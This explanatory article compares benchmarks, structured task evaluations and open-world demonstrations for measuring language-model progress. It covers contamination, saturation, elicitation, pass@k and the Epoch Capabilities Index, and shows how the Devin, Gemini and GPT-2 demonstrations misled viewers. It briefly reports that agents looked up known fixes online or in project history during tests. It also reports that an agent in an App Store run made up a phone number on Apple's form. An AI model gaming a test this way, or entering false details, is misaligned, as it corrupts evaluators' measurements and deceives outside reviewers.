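# Measuring AI progress by demonstration or by benchmark: task-based evaluation of language models

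## What demonstrations, benchmarks and task evaluations are

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text and writes new text in reply to an instruction. Claude, GPT and Gemini are well-known model families. People commonly test what a new model can do in two ways. They give it a fixed set of tasks and count how many it gets right, or they give it one substantial piece of work and examine the result closely. The two methods can give quite different impressions of the same model.

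Most of the work relevant here uses agents, which are language models that act in a loop with tools. An agent runs a command or clicks on a web page, reads the result, and decides what to do next until it ends the task. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and scaffold together, which readers of scores easily forget. The scaffold can greatly affect the score. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano model on the same coding tasks in two scaffolds. It solved 37.4% of them with a bare command line and 52.1% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold. The full-size GPT-5.4 gained only about four points from the same switch, so its lead over the small model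 shrank from 13 points to less than 3.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run the same way on every model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes it as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

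A demonstration is a published case of a model doing a task, offered as evidence of what the model can do. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into something a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000, and the compiler could compile the Linux kernel, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues recount in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).

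A structured task evaluation falls between a demonstration and a benchmark. Evaluators use realistic tasks but fix and report the setup, limits and grading so that other people can repeat the evaluation.

### Fixing software, measured three ways

The simplest way to test whether a model can repair a program is a multiple-choice question. In *CodeMMLU*, Nguyen Manh, Phan Chau and colleagues (2024) took short programs with a known bug and mixed the real repair with wrong ones written by a language model, which run but do not fully fix the bug. The model reads the program and picks a repair. A high score means that it can recognise a good fix written by somebody else, which is a small part of a programmer's job. Picking an answer can also be harder for a model than writing one. When the same researchers turned an older set of code-writing exercises into multiple-choice questions, the models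 of the time did worse than they had when writing the code themselves.

SWE-bench Verified is much closer to a programmer's job. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects, which software engineers screened for fairness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model gets the text of a bug report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to find the fault and write a change that fixes it. Tests that the model never sees then check the change. Some of these tests fail on the unrepaired code and must now pass. Others passed before and must still pass, so a fix that breaks something else gets no credit.

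A similar current example is *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), for which working engineers wrote 100 new change requests for codebases they knew. The requests are short, with a median of 148 words, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Before accepting a task, the team checked that its grader gave full marks to the engineer's own solution and none to the untouched code. The team ran seven models five times each under the same limits. ExpertCrowd-SWE is a benchmark, but its realistic tasks and documented conditions also make it a structured task evaluation. Outsiders can repeat only part of it because the team published 24 tasks and kept 76 private.

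Kapoor and colleagues went further and asked Claude Opus 4.6, in a scaffold called OpenClaw, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, for $25. Apple approved it ten days later. Monitoring the review queue brought the total cost to roughly $1,000.

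The team wanted to study how an agent handles forms, credentials and an outside reviewer, which no set of hidden tests covers. But the demonstration was only one run of one agent on one easy app. Apple also approved the app without catching that its sound switch does nothing.

### Validity, saturation, contamination and elicitation

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. As evidence that a model can fix software, the multiple-choice score has low construct validity and the hidden tests have more. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. The review stops at 2024, so it misses most recent benchmarks for agents.

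A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. OpenAI's *A new generation of intelligence* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, which leaves a better model two points to gain. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated only when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. It calls the result stagnation when models bunch together without nearing the ceiling. DeepSWE, a coding benchmark of 113 tasks, may be an example. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that four leading models score around 72% on it, within 0.9 points of one another, which is equivalent to about one task.

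Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, but that count depends on how they measure saturation. Their index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so in practice it measures how close together the top scores are, whether they are near 98% or 40%. It also depends on how much weight they give to the size of the test set. Changing that weight moves most benchmarks into a different saturation band, although their order stays much the same.

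Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. OpenAI compares contamination of training data to showing students the exam and its solutions beforehand. When given a fragment of one SWE-bench Verified problem, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original human fix, including the exact new condition in the code. Agents can also find answers during the test. CAIS found agents searching a project's stored history or the internet for the fix that programmers had already made, and had to hide the history and block the relevant sites. Partly because of contamination, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after judging about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken.

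Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance, through tools, budget and instructions. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look incapable. In the App Store run, Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was being evaluated and that they would count avoidable requests for help. They also told it that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block software. They thought that without this assurance the agent might have struggled on alone when it should have asked for help. But when Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up, and the researchers suspect that their wording had encouraged it to limit its requests.

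### Five levels and five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues arrange evaluations along a gradient with five levels, from cheap and automatic to slow and laborious:

- Single-turn questions and answers, where a model answers one question and a program can usually check the reply. MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, belongs here, and so does CodeMMLU.
- Open-ended chat, where the model writes a free reply to a request and a judge, often another language model, rates it. WildBench does this with requests from real users.
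- Outcome-only agent benchmarks, where an agent works with tools but the score depends only on the end result. SWE-bench is the standard example.
- Agent benchmarks with log analysis, where evaluators also study the run logs, the full records of each agent's messages, actions and results. The research group METR does so in its work on time horizons, which estimates how long a task, in skilled human time, a model can complete half the time.
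- Open-world evaluations: one or a few long tasks in a real setting, which people judge mainly by reading closely what the agent did. The App Store run and the C compiler are both of this kind.

Higher-level evaluations do not replace lower-level ones, because a question-and-answer benchmark covers thousands of topics in an afternoon, far more than any open-world evaluation does.

The categories are not sharply separated. GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional work tasks, resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade the work by hand and an outcome-only benchmark when a language model grades it. Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to classify doubtful cases. ExpertCrowd-SWE and the App Store run differ widely on most of these dimensions.

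| Dimension | ExpertCrowd-SWE | App Store run |
|---|---|---|
| Openness: a live setting or a sealed one | Offline copy of a codebase | The real App Store, with Apple's reviewers |
| Complexity and duration | One change request | A whole product, over ten days |
| Number of tasks | 100 | 1 |
| Human intervention during the run | None | Five times |
| Method of judging | Weighted score, almost all from automatic checks | Publication of the app, plus a close reading of the logs |

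A human intervention is any step a person takes during a run to help the agent past an obstacle. The App Store run had five. The researchers attribute only one to the agent, which had lost track of where its login details were. The others came from a crash in the scaffold and from approvals that Apple or the researchers required.

No single dimension determines whether an evaluation counts as open-world. The C compiler agents worked in a sealed environment, but Kapoor and colleagues still count the project as an open-world evaluation because it was one long task that people supervised and judged on its specifics. The App Store run is a weaker example of long duration than its ten days suggest. That dimension concerns tasks that would take a person days or weeks of effort, and this agent spent nearly all of its time waiting for Apple.

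### Best case, typical attempt and comparison

A published result can be evidence about what a model can do at its best, what it does on a typical attempt, or which of two models is better. People often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

Finding out the best a model can do requires a generous budget, several tries if needed, and someone to remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Demonstrations and open-world evaluations suit this purpose because one well-documented success is enough to show that the task can be done under those conditions. Kapoor and colleagues value them mainly as early warning. If an agent can get an app past Apple's review today with a little help, app stores may soon face many such submissions, and they notified Apple four weeks before publishing. A single success gives almost no evidence of how often further attempts would succeed.

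A company that plans to give its bug reports to an agent needs to know how the agent typically performs. It should be tested on many tasks like the company's own, with several attempts at each, on the budget the company would pay, and without human help. A structured task evaluation suits this purpose best, but an ordinary benchmark is enough if its tasks are close to the company's work.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, measures what an agent can do at best, while pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, measures how reliable it is. If an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts, each independent of the others, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect them to work every time. The gap between best-case and reliable performance can be wide. On ExpertCrowd-SWE,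 the top model averaged 67.3% with partial credit, but on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs.

Comparing two models takes the most runs of the three, because the difference between good models is often smaller than the variation between attempts. Both models need many attempts at the same tasks under the same limits. Benchmarks and structured task evaluations can provide this, but even they can't always separate closely matched models. Vrdoljak and colleagues gave each model about 500 runs and found no statistically significant gap between Claude Opus 5.5 (67.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (63.7%), though they could rank both above Claude Fable 5.1 (46.5%). One demonstration from each of the top two would not have helped rank them, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models.

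The gap between GPT-5.4 and its nano version also depends on the scaffold. It is wide on the bare command line and narrow in Codex, so the more useful figure for somebody choosing between them is the one from the scaffold they intend to use. A saturated benchmark is no use for choosing between the leading models, but it can still measure how reliably each one does the work, and at what cost.

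## Choosing between a benchmark and a demonstration

A benchmark score can be too high or too low as a guide to what a model can do in practice. People who would rather judge progress by open-ended tasks argue that both errors are common and that they grow as agents improve. Kapoor and colleagues make the fullest version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A task precise enough for a program to score is also precise enough to train on, so scores can rise faster than the ability behind them.
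2. Test items, or close paraphrases of them, leak into training data.
3. Sandboxes, the sealed settings in which most agents take tests, leave out much of what makes real work difficult.
4. Evaluators who run hundreds of tasks can afford only a small budget for each, so agents stop short of what they could do.
5. Obstacles such as CAPTCHAs count as failures even when they have nothing to do with the ability under test.

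Points 1 to 3 make scores too high, and points 4 and 5 make them too low. Kapoor and colleagues conclude only that open-world evaluations should complement benchmarks. To conclude that open-ended tasks track progress *better* than scores, one would also have to show that they avoid these errors without introducing others as bad.

### Scores that are too high

Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. A benchmark for agents also needs tasks and a program to check the results. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Harbor, a leading platform for running such benchmarks, is also a training platform. A developer can therefore raise a model's score without cheating, by training it on thousands of similar tasks, even if the test itself stays secret. Training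 for higher scores can also make a model worse at the job. A model that always guesses will get more multiple-choice medical questions right than one that responds that it is unsure, but it will be less useful to a doctor.

It is hard to tell how much of recent progress comes from this kind of practice. In October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks, so that 60% of the weight fell on tests with private questions or answers. The best open-weights model (one that developers offer for download) trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version and by 12 on the new one. The gap may have grown because developers of open-weights models had tuned them to public tests, but the firm also swapped in different tasks, and the gap is widest on two benchmarks that it doesn't describe as private.

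Another possible explanation, from Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), is that developers with less money concentrate on a few central areas such as coding. That would fit one odd result in the new index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weights model 12 points behind overall, has the top score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark.

Epoch also has evidence that training carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret and that developers probably never trained them on. In MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds an existing program, models do nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in popular ones. Point 1 therefore justifies discounting a score, but not ignoring it.

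Private questions are a reasonable answer to leaks. They do nothing about practice on similar tasks, and outsiders can't inspect them for mistakes.

The evidence on sandboxes is harder to interpret because it depends on what people expected a score to mean. On a 2026 podcast, two benchmark builders at Epoch AI, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, disagreed about GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks. Adamczewski said that OpenAI had presented it as something like a leading indicator of automation, and that high scores hadn't been followed by the gains in productivity statistics one might have hoped for. Burnham replied that GDPval tested only self-contained jobs, in which the model receives the documents it needs and produces another document. He said that models had become much better at jobs like that, and that nobody should have expected more.

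Burnham is right about what the test measures, but Adamczewski's complaint is about a pattern of benchmark scores suggesting more practical value than models turn out to have. He said that in 2020 he would have expected a model that could answer half the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, to have much larger economic effects than such models have had. Similarly, project maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

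A high score can also hide unreliability on easy work. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. This is good evidence that ordinary scores overstate models' reliability, but the researchers fixed the problem by changing the scoring rule while still using a benchmark.

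### Scores that are too low

Artificial Analysis's results show the effect of budget. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, for about ten times the cost per task ($0.98 against $10.04). At low effort it scored one point below Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller model, at full effort. Effort also matters more on this version of the index than on the previous one. GPT-6.1 Sol now gains 20 points between its lowest and highest settings, up from 10.

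Ten dollars is still far less than the $20,000 Carlini spent on the C compiler. While developing MirrorCode, Adamczewski let agents use hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and sometimes about a billion, on one program. The agents hadn't finished the largest programs, which had around 100,000 lines. His best guess was that they would with more tokens, but he was very unsure. A benchmark that stopped them much earlier would have recorded the same failure for an agent close to finishing and for one making no progress.

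Obstacles can also affect benchmark scores. In the App Store run, Apple's system blocked software from clicking through the login prompts that ask for a second proof of identity, so a person had to step in. Kapoor and colleagues note that a benchmark would have to engineer around such a block or wrongly count it against the agent. Scores on web-browsing benchmarks depend partly on how often a CAPTCHA happens to appear. Scores can also vary with the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

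But whether an obstacle is incidental depends on the question. Somebody studying whether agents can handle Apple's forms should help the agent past the login prompt. A company that wants an agent to submit apps unsupervised should count getting stuck at the prompt as a failure, because its own agent would get stuck there too. Points 4 and 5 are strong reasons to distrust a benchmark as a measure of the best a model can do, but they matter much less to a buyer with an ordinary budget.

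### How fast benchmarks wear out

Even a well-made benchmark eventually saturates. Lee (2026) traces this for MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Its successor, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), has difficult questions with short, checkable answers that a quick web search won't find. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) and a ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* give later HLE scores.

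| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | Lee |
| MMLU | 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | Lee |
| MMLU | 2024 | GPT-4o | 88.7% | Lee |
| MMLU | 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | Lee |
| HLE | Launch, early 2025 | o1 | 8.3% | Live Science |
| HLE | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | Live Science |
| HLE | Later in 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | Artificial Analysis |
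| HLE-Diamond | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | Artificial Analysis |

MMLU is no longer useful for measuring the leading models. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Lee observed in April 2026 that companies had stopped reporting MMLU scores. Random guessing would score 25%, so the bottom quarter of the scale was never much use either.

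HLE hasn't reached that point. Lee gives its starting score as 13.4%, from o3-mini, which wasn't among the models in the launch test. The score has risen quickly from either starting point. HLE's creators thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025, and the best score was 48.4% by February 2026. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy evaluation, along with GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The firm has replaced it with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, so the 68% in the table is not directly comparable with the scores above it. HLE-Diamond still separates the leading models on knowledge questions, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. Both answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly.

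### What a higher score means

A rise from 40% to 50% on a benchmark doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability, because scores depend on how many tasks of each difficulty the designers included. For example, CritPt has 70 research-level physics questions. Seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis dropped those and scores models on the other 40. GPT-6 Astra gets 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro gets 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both can also solve the 30 dropped questions, the same models would score about 84% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 15 points.

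Benchmark scores can rank models, but judging whether progress has slowed, or whether a model is halfway to an expert's ability, requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of ability, as degrees do for temperature. The percentage of tasks solved is not such a scale, because a ten-point jump might come from broad improvement or from one new skill that lets the model solve a batch of similar tasks. METR's time horizons have a natural unit, human working time, but going from one hour to two need not represent the same gain in ability as going from two to three.

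For this reason some authors prefer to track milestones, such as the first app that an agent publishes by itself, or to set an old model's output beside a new one's and let readers judge. This avoids false precision but doesn't produce agreement. When Carlini published the C compiler, enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would produce and were unimpressed. Both had a point, and the demonstration couldn't settle how big an advance it was.

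### The case for benchmarks

A benchmark lets researchers who have never met work toward the same target. Kapoor and colleagues criticize benchmarks, but they also cite the statistician David Donoho's view that such shared targets are the "secret sauce" behind 50 years of success in machine learning.

Benchmarks are also cheap to repeat, though less so than they used to be. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the top model on the index costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task on average. That is expensive for a test question, but the budget for the C compiler would still pay for about 750 such tasks. Because the conditions are fixed, the firm can also rank 74 models together, while no one is likely to commission a compiler from each of them.

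Comparing models across years is harder. GPT-2 would score zero on today's hard mathematics tests, and any current model would get nearly everything right on the tests GPT-2 did poorly on. No single benchmark covers this whole range of ability, so Epoch AI combines many of them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same numerical scale. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

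score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope, a, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most.

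Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of about 23% and 88%. For a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 4, it predicts less than 0.1% and about 2%. The same difference in capability produces a much larger gap in scores on the first benchmark than on the second, so a chart of any single benchmark gives a poor picture of the pace of progress.

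Ho and colleagues know only the scores, so they use a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they were tested on. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them using an old benchmark called WinoGrande, and Epoch rescales the numbers for the published index.

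The latest top scores are close together. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Within a week, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. An Epoch data insight from September 2026 found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra amounts to about four months of progress.

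A single number can summarize a model's capability because benchmark scores are highly correlated. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions explain an average of 81% of the variation between models. Their capability estimates also track the logarithm of METR's time horizons closely (R² = 0.85).

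This correlation doesn't show that models have one underlying general ability. Epoch AI offers two explanations and doesn't choose between them. The scores may share a common factor, like IQ in humans. Or companies may work on every subject before each release, for instance by buying training data for each, which would raise all the scores together even without a common factor. Nearly everything about language models has also improved since 2020, and any two things that rise over the same years will correlate.

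The exceptions look systematic. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Six different models rank first on at least one of Artificial Analysis's nine benchmarks. Someone who needs a model for one kind of work should look at the benchmark closest to that work before the index.

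The index doesn't really solve the scale problem either. The gap between two models depends partly on the choice to use an S-shaped curve of the same form for every benchmark, and a different curve would stretch some gaps and shrink others. Epoch considers the index very useful for detecting whether progress has sped up, and it probably is. But benchmark builders choose tasks that separate the current leading models, and if they add many coding tasks just as models become good at coding, the index can speed up more than general ability does. Epoch also hasn't yet established that a point on the index corresponds to any fixed amount of real-world impact.

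### Whether harder benchmarks are still possible

Most of this discussion would be of only historical interest if nobody could build new tests that current models fail. Epoch AI's staff think that people give up on benchmarks too easily. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) accepts that benchmarks made of text-only, easily graded tasks that human experts can do in a few hours are obsolete. It proposes dropping at least one of those conditions.

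- Add images. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. In spring 2026 the best models scored around 40%.
- Make the tasks longer. MirrorCode can scale from programs of ten lines to some of the largest ever written.
- Accept output that is hard to grade, and borrow judges who already do the grading. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' work.
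- Ask for more than human experts can do. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check.

Results from late 2026 mostly support Epoch. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark built from work in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and the best model scored 12%. The best score on FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of coding tasks, was 46%. But a low score alone doesn't prove that a benchmark is hard in the right way. SWE-Bench Pro also seemed to leave room for models to improve until OpenAI judged many of its tasks to be broken.

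A more serious worry is how quickly models saturate benchmarks. Adamczewski planned MirrorCode to be very hard, but models had saturated many of its early tasks before its release. He and Burnham suggest publishing small sets of tasks early and using AI to help build them. When pressed, Adamczewski put the gain from AI at about a factor of two, but admitted that people estimate this badly. Burnham argues that even a benchmark on which models score 100% from the first day is informative, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. That is true, but such a benchmark can't measure any further improvement. Open mathematical problems have a related limit, because later models can look up a solution once somebody publishes it.

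Longer tasks and human judges also bring benchmarks closer to open-world evaluations. Burnham expects some future benchmarks to look like case studies that evaluators repeat every few months using a standard method. One of Epoch's favourite examples is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates.

### The weaknesses of open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of testing agents outside a sandbox. Evaluators run an open-world task only a few times, and two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of two different agents. If one agent publishes an app and another fails, the better agent may have failed by chance. Results from two groups can also be impossible to compare, even when both set nominally the same task.

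Evaluating a long task also takes expertise, because most long tasks have no simple pass mark and someone who knows the field has to spend hours on the output. This limits who can run such an evaluation and who can check one. The run log can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, and a reader may miss something important even with software to help. When people have helped the agent during the task, readers also have to work out how much of the result the agent produced itself.

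The setting of a demonstration also changes over time. Apple can revise its forms or its review policy, and material that an agent can use keeps appearing on the internet. Demonstrations can also leak, as benchmarks do. Kapoor and colleagues published the full logs of their App Store run so that others could check their analysis, and an agent that attempts the same task next year may find those logs and follow them. Its success would then be weaker evidence of its own ability and couldn't be compared fairly with the original run.

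So the premises of the argument are mostly sound, but the strong conclusion doesn't follow. Open-ended tasks can reveal abilities that benchmarks miss, but they are less good at measuring how much better one model is than the last, and claims about the pace of progress usually depend on that measurement.

### Choosing by the question

A workable rule is to use a benchmark when the evaluation has to produce a comparison and an open-ended task when it has to produce an example.

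Comparing models, or checking whether an update has made one worse, calls for a benchmark that the models haven't saturated and whose tasks resemble the work in question. For comparisons across several years, an index that combines many benchmarks is safer than any single benchmark. The index is more reliable for ranking models and showing the direction of change than for measuring the size of the gap between models.

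An open-ended task is a good way to find out whether any model can do something yet, or what stops it. It is most useful when no benchmark includes the hard part of the work, such as dealing with an outside reviewer. Deciding whether to rely on an agent for a particular job still requires a structured evaluation using tasks from that job.

When it isn't clear which kind of question one has, an easy way to start is to follow Burnham's advice to benchmark builders and give the task to an agent by hand to see how far it gets. If the agent still fails after someone has spent half a day trying to get the best out of it, the task is a good candidate for a benchmark. If it succeeds straight away, a benchmark of similar tasks would probably be close to saturated before anyone finished building it.

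## Judging what one success proves

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but not how often it would succeed again. Developers publish successes and rarely mention failures, so a reader usually sees one attempt without knowing how many others there were.

### The arithmetic of selection

A model that succeeds at a task on 5% of attempts has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. If its developer publishes one success, it could look just like a success from a model that succeeds on 90% of attempts.

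How much a success should change a reader's mind depends on how probable that success was under each success rate. If the developer announces a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, the evidence favours a 90% rate over a 5% rate by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18 to 1. If the developer picks the success from 20 hidden tries, a model with a 90% rate was almost certain to produce at least one and a model with a 5% rate had a 64% chance, so the evidence favours the 90% rate by only about 1.6 to 1. The last column of the table is for a reader who began by thinking the two rates equally likely.

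| Tries made | Chance that the 5% model has a success to show | Evidence for the 90% model | Reader's belief in the 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 14% | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 to 1 | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| 50 | 92% | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |

A cherry-picked success is still strong evidence that the task is possible. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.2% chance of at least one success in 20 tries, while a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance. A success picked from 20 tries therefore favours the 5% model by about 320 to 1.

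The usual way to estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, comes from the 2021 paper that introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code (not the present scaffold of that name). An evaluator runs the task n times, counts c successes, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures. With one success in 20 runs, pass@1 is 5%, pass@5 is 25% and pass@10 is 50%. In the paper, Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming exercises with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. Hidden tests picked out the programs that worked. A programmer without those tests would have had 100 programs to read.

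The 64% figure assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. This assumption can fail badly when the success rate is an average over many tasks, as it often is. A model with a 5% average might solve one task in 20 every time and the others never. Retrying a failed task would gain nothing, but the developer could still find a success by trying 20 different tasks. This selection is harder to notice because the developer can truthfully report that the model succeeded on its first attempt at the task.

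Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing pass@k for a large k, or the success rate per dollar, alongside a best-case result, but few demonstrations include either.

### How demonstrations mislead

The simplest problem in judging one success is not knowing how many tries it took. OpenAI's launch of GPT-2 in February 2019 is an early example of avoiding this problem by reporting the number. A person wrote two sentences about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the model continued them as a fluent news story. OpenAI said the story took 10 tries and an essay against recycling took 25. It also said that the model wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on topics common in its training data.

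With the label, a reader can do the sum. A model with only a 7% chance of writing a story that good would produce at least one in ten tries about half the time. Anyone who met the story without its label could easily have taken it for the model's normal standard. (Even the chosen story described the unicorns as "four-horned".)

A developer can also choose a flattering task. In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer, and published a video of Devin doing a paid job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The job was to run somebody else's image-recognition model for spotting road damage. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job advertisement and the public code. The client had asked for instructions for setting up the model on an Amazon cloud server. Cognition gave Devin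 a looser request to get the model working, and Devin didn't deliver the instructions. Brown also found that some of the errors Devin fixed on screen were in code Devin had written itself. Brown did the work in a little over half an hour, while the timestamps in the video suggested Devin had taken hours.

Devin did get the model running, so the video was evidence of some ability, but it was poor evidence that Devin could do freelance jobs as clients specify them. In January 2025, three researchers at Answer.AI, a small research lab, reported giving Devin 20 tasks of their own over about a month. Devin succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. The researchers couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would work. Twenty tasks leave a wide margin of error, and Answer.AI used a later version of Devin than the one in the video. For somebody thinking of buying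 Devin at the time, 3 in 20 was still a much better guide than a job that Cognition had picked.

Google edited its December 2023 video of its Gemini model in a way that misled viewers. Gemini appeared to watch through a camera as a person drew, gestured and talked, and to answer aloud. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg reported the next day that Google had actually given the model still frames and typed prompts. Google had disclosed in a note under the video that it had cut delays and shortened replies, and it gave the actual prompts on its developer blog.

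In one scene, the person silently makes the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini names the game. The blog showed that the model had received pictures of the three gestures together, with a question and a hint that it was a game. Google said the model's answers were real, but recognising a game from three selected pictures and a hint is much easier than following a live scene.

That hint was a small piece of human help. In research, the help can be substantial and hard to separate from the model's contribution. First Proof is a set of ten research-level mathematics problems whose authors had solved them but not yet published the solutions. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company reported that at least five of its model's ten proofs had a high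 chance of being correct. It also described what its staff had done:

- They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after hearing from experts.
- They passed material between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style.
- For some problems they chose the best of "a few attempts", without giving a number.

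OpenAI acknowledged that this was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. "Five out of ten" is therefore the result for a model with expert supervisors. The model alone would probably have scored lower, but the published account doesn't include enough information to calculate by how much.

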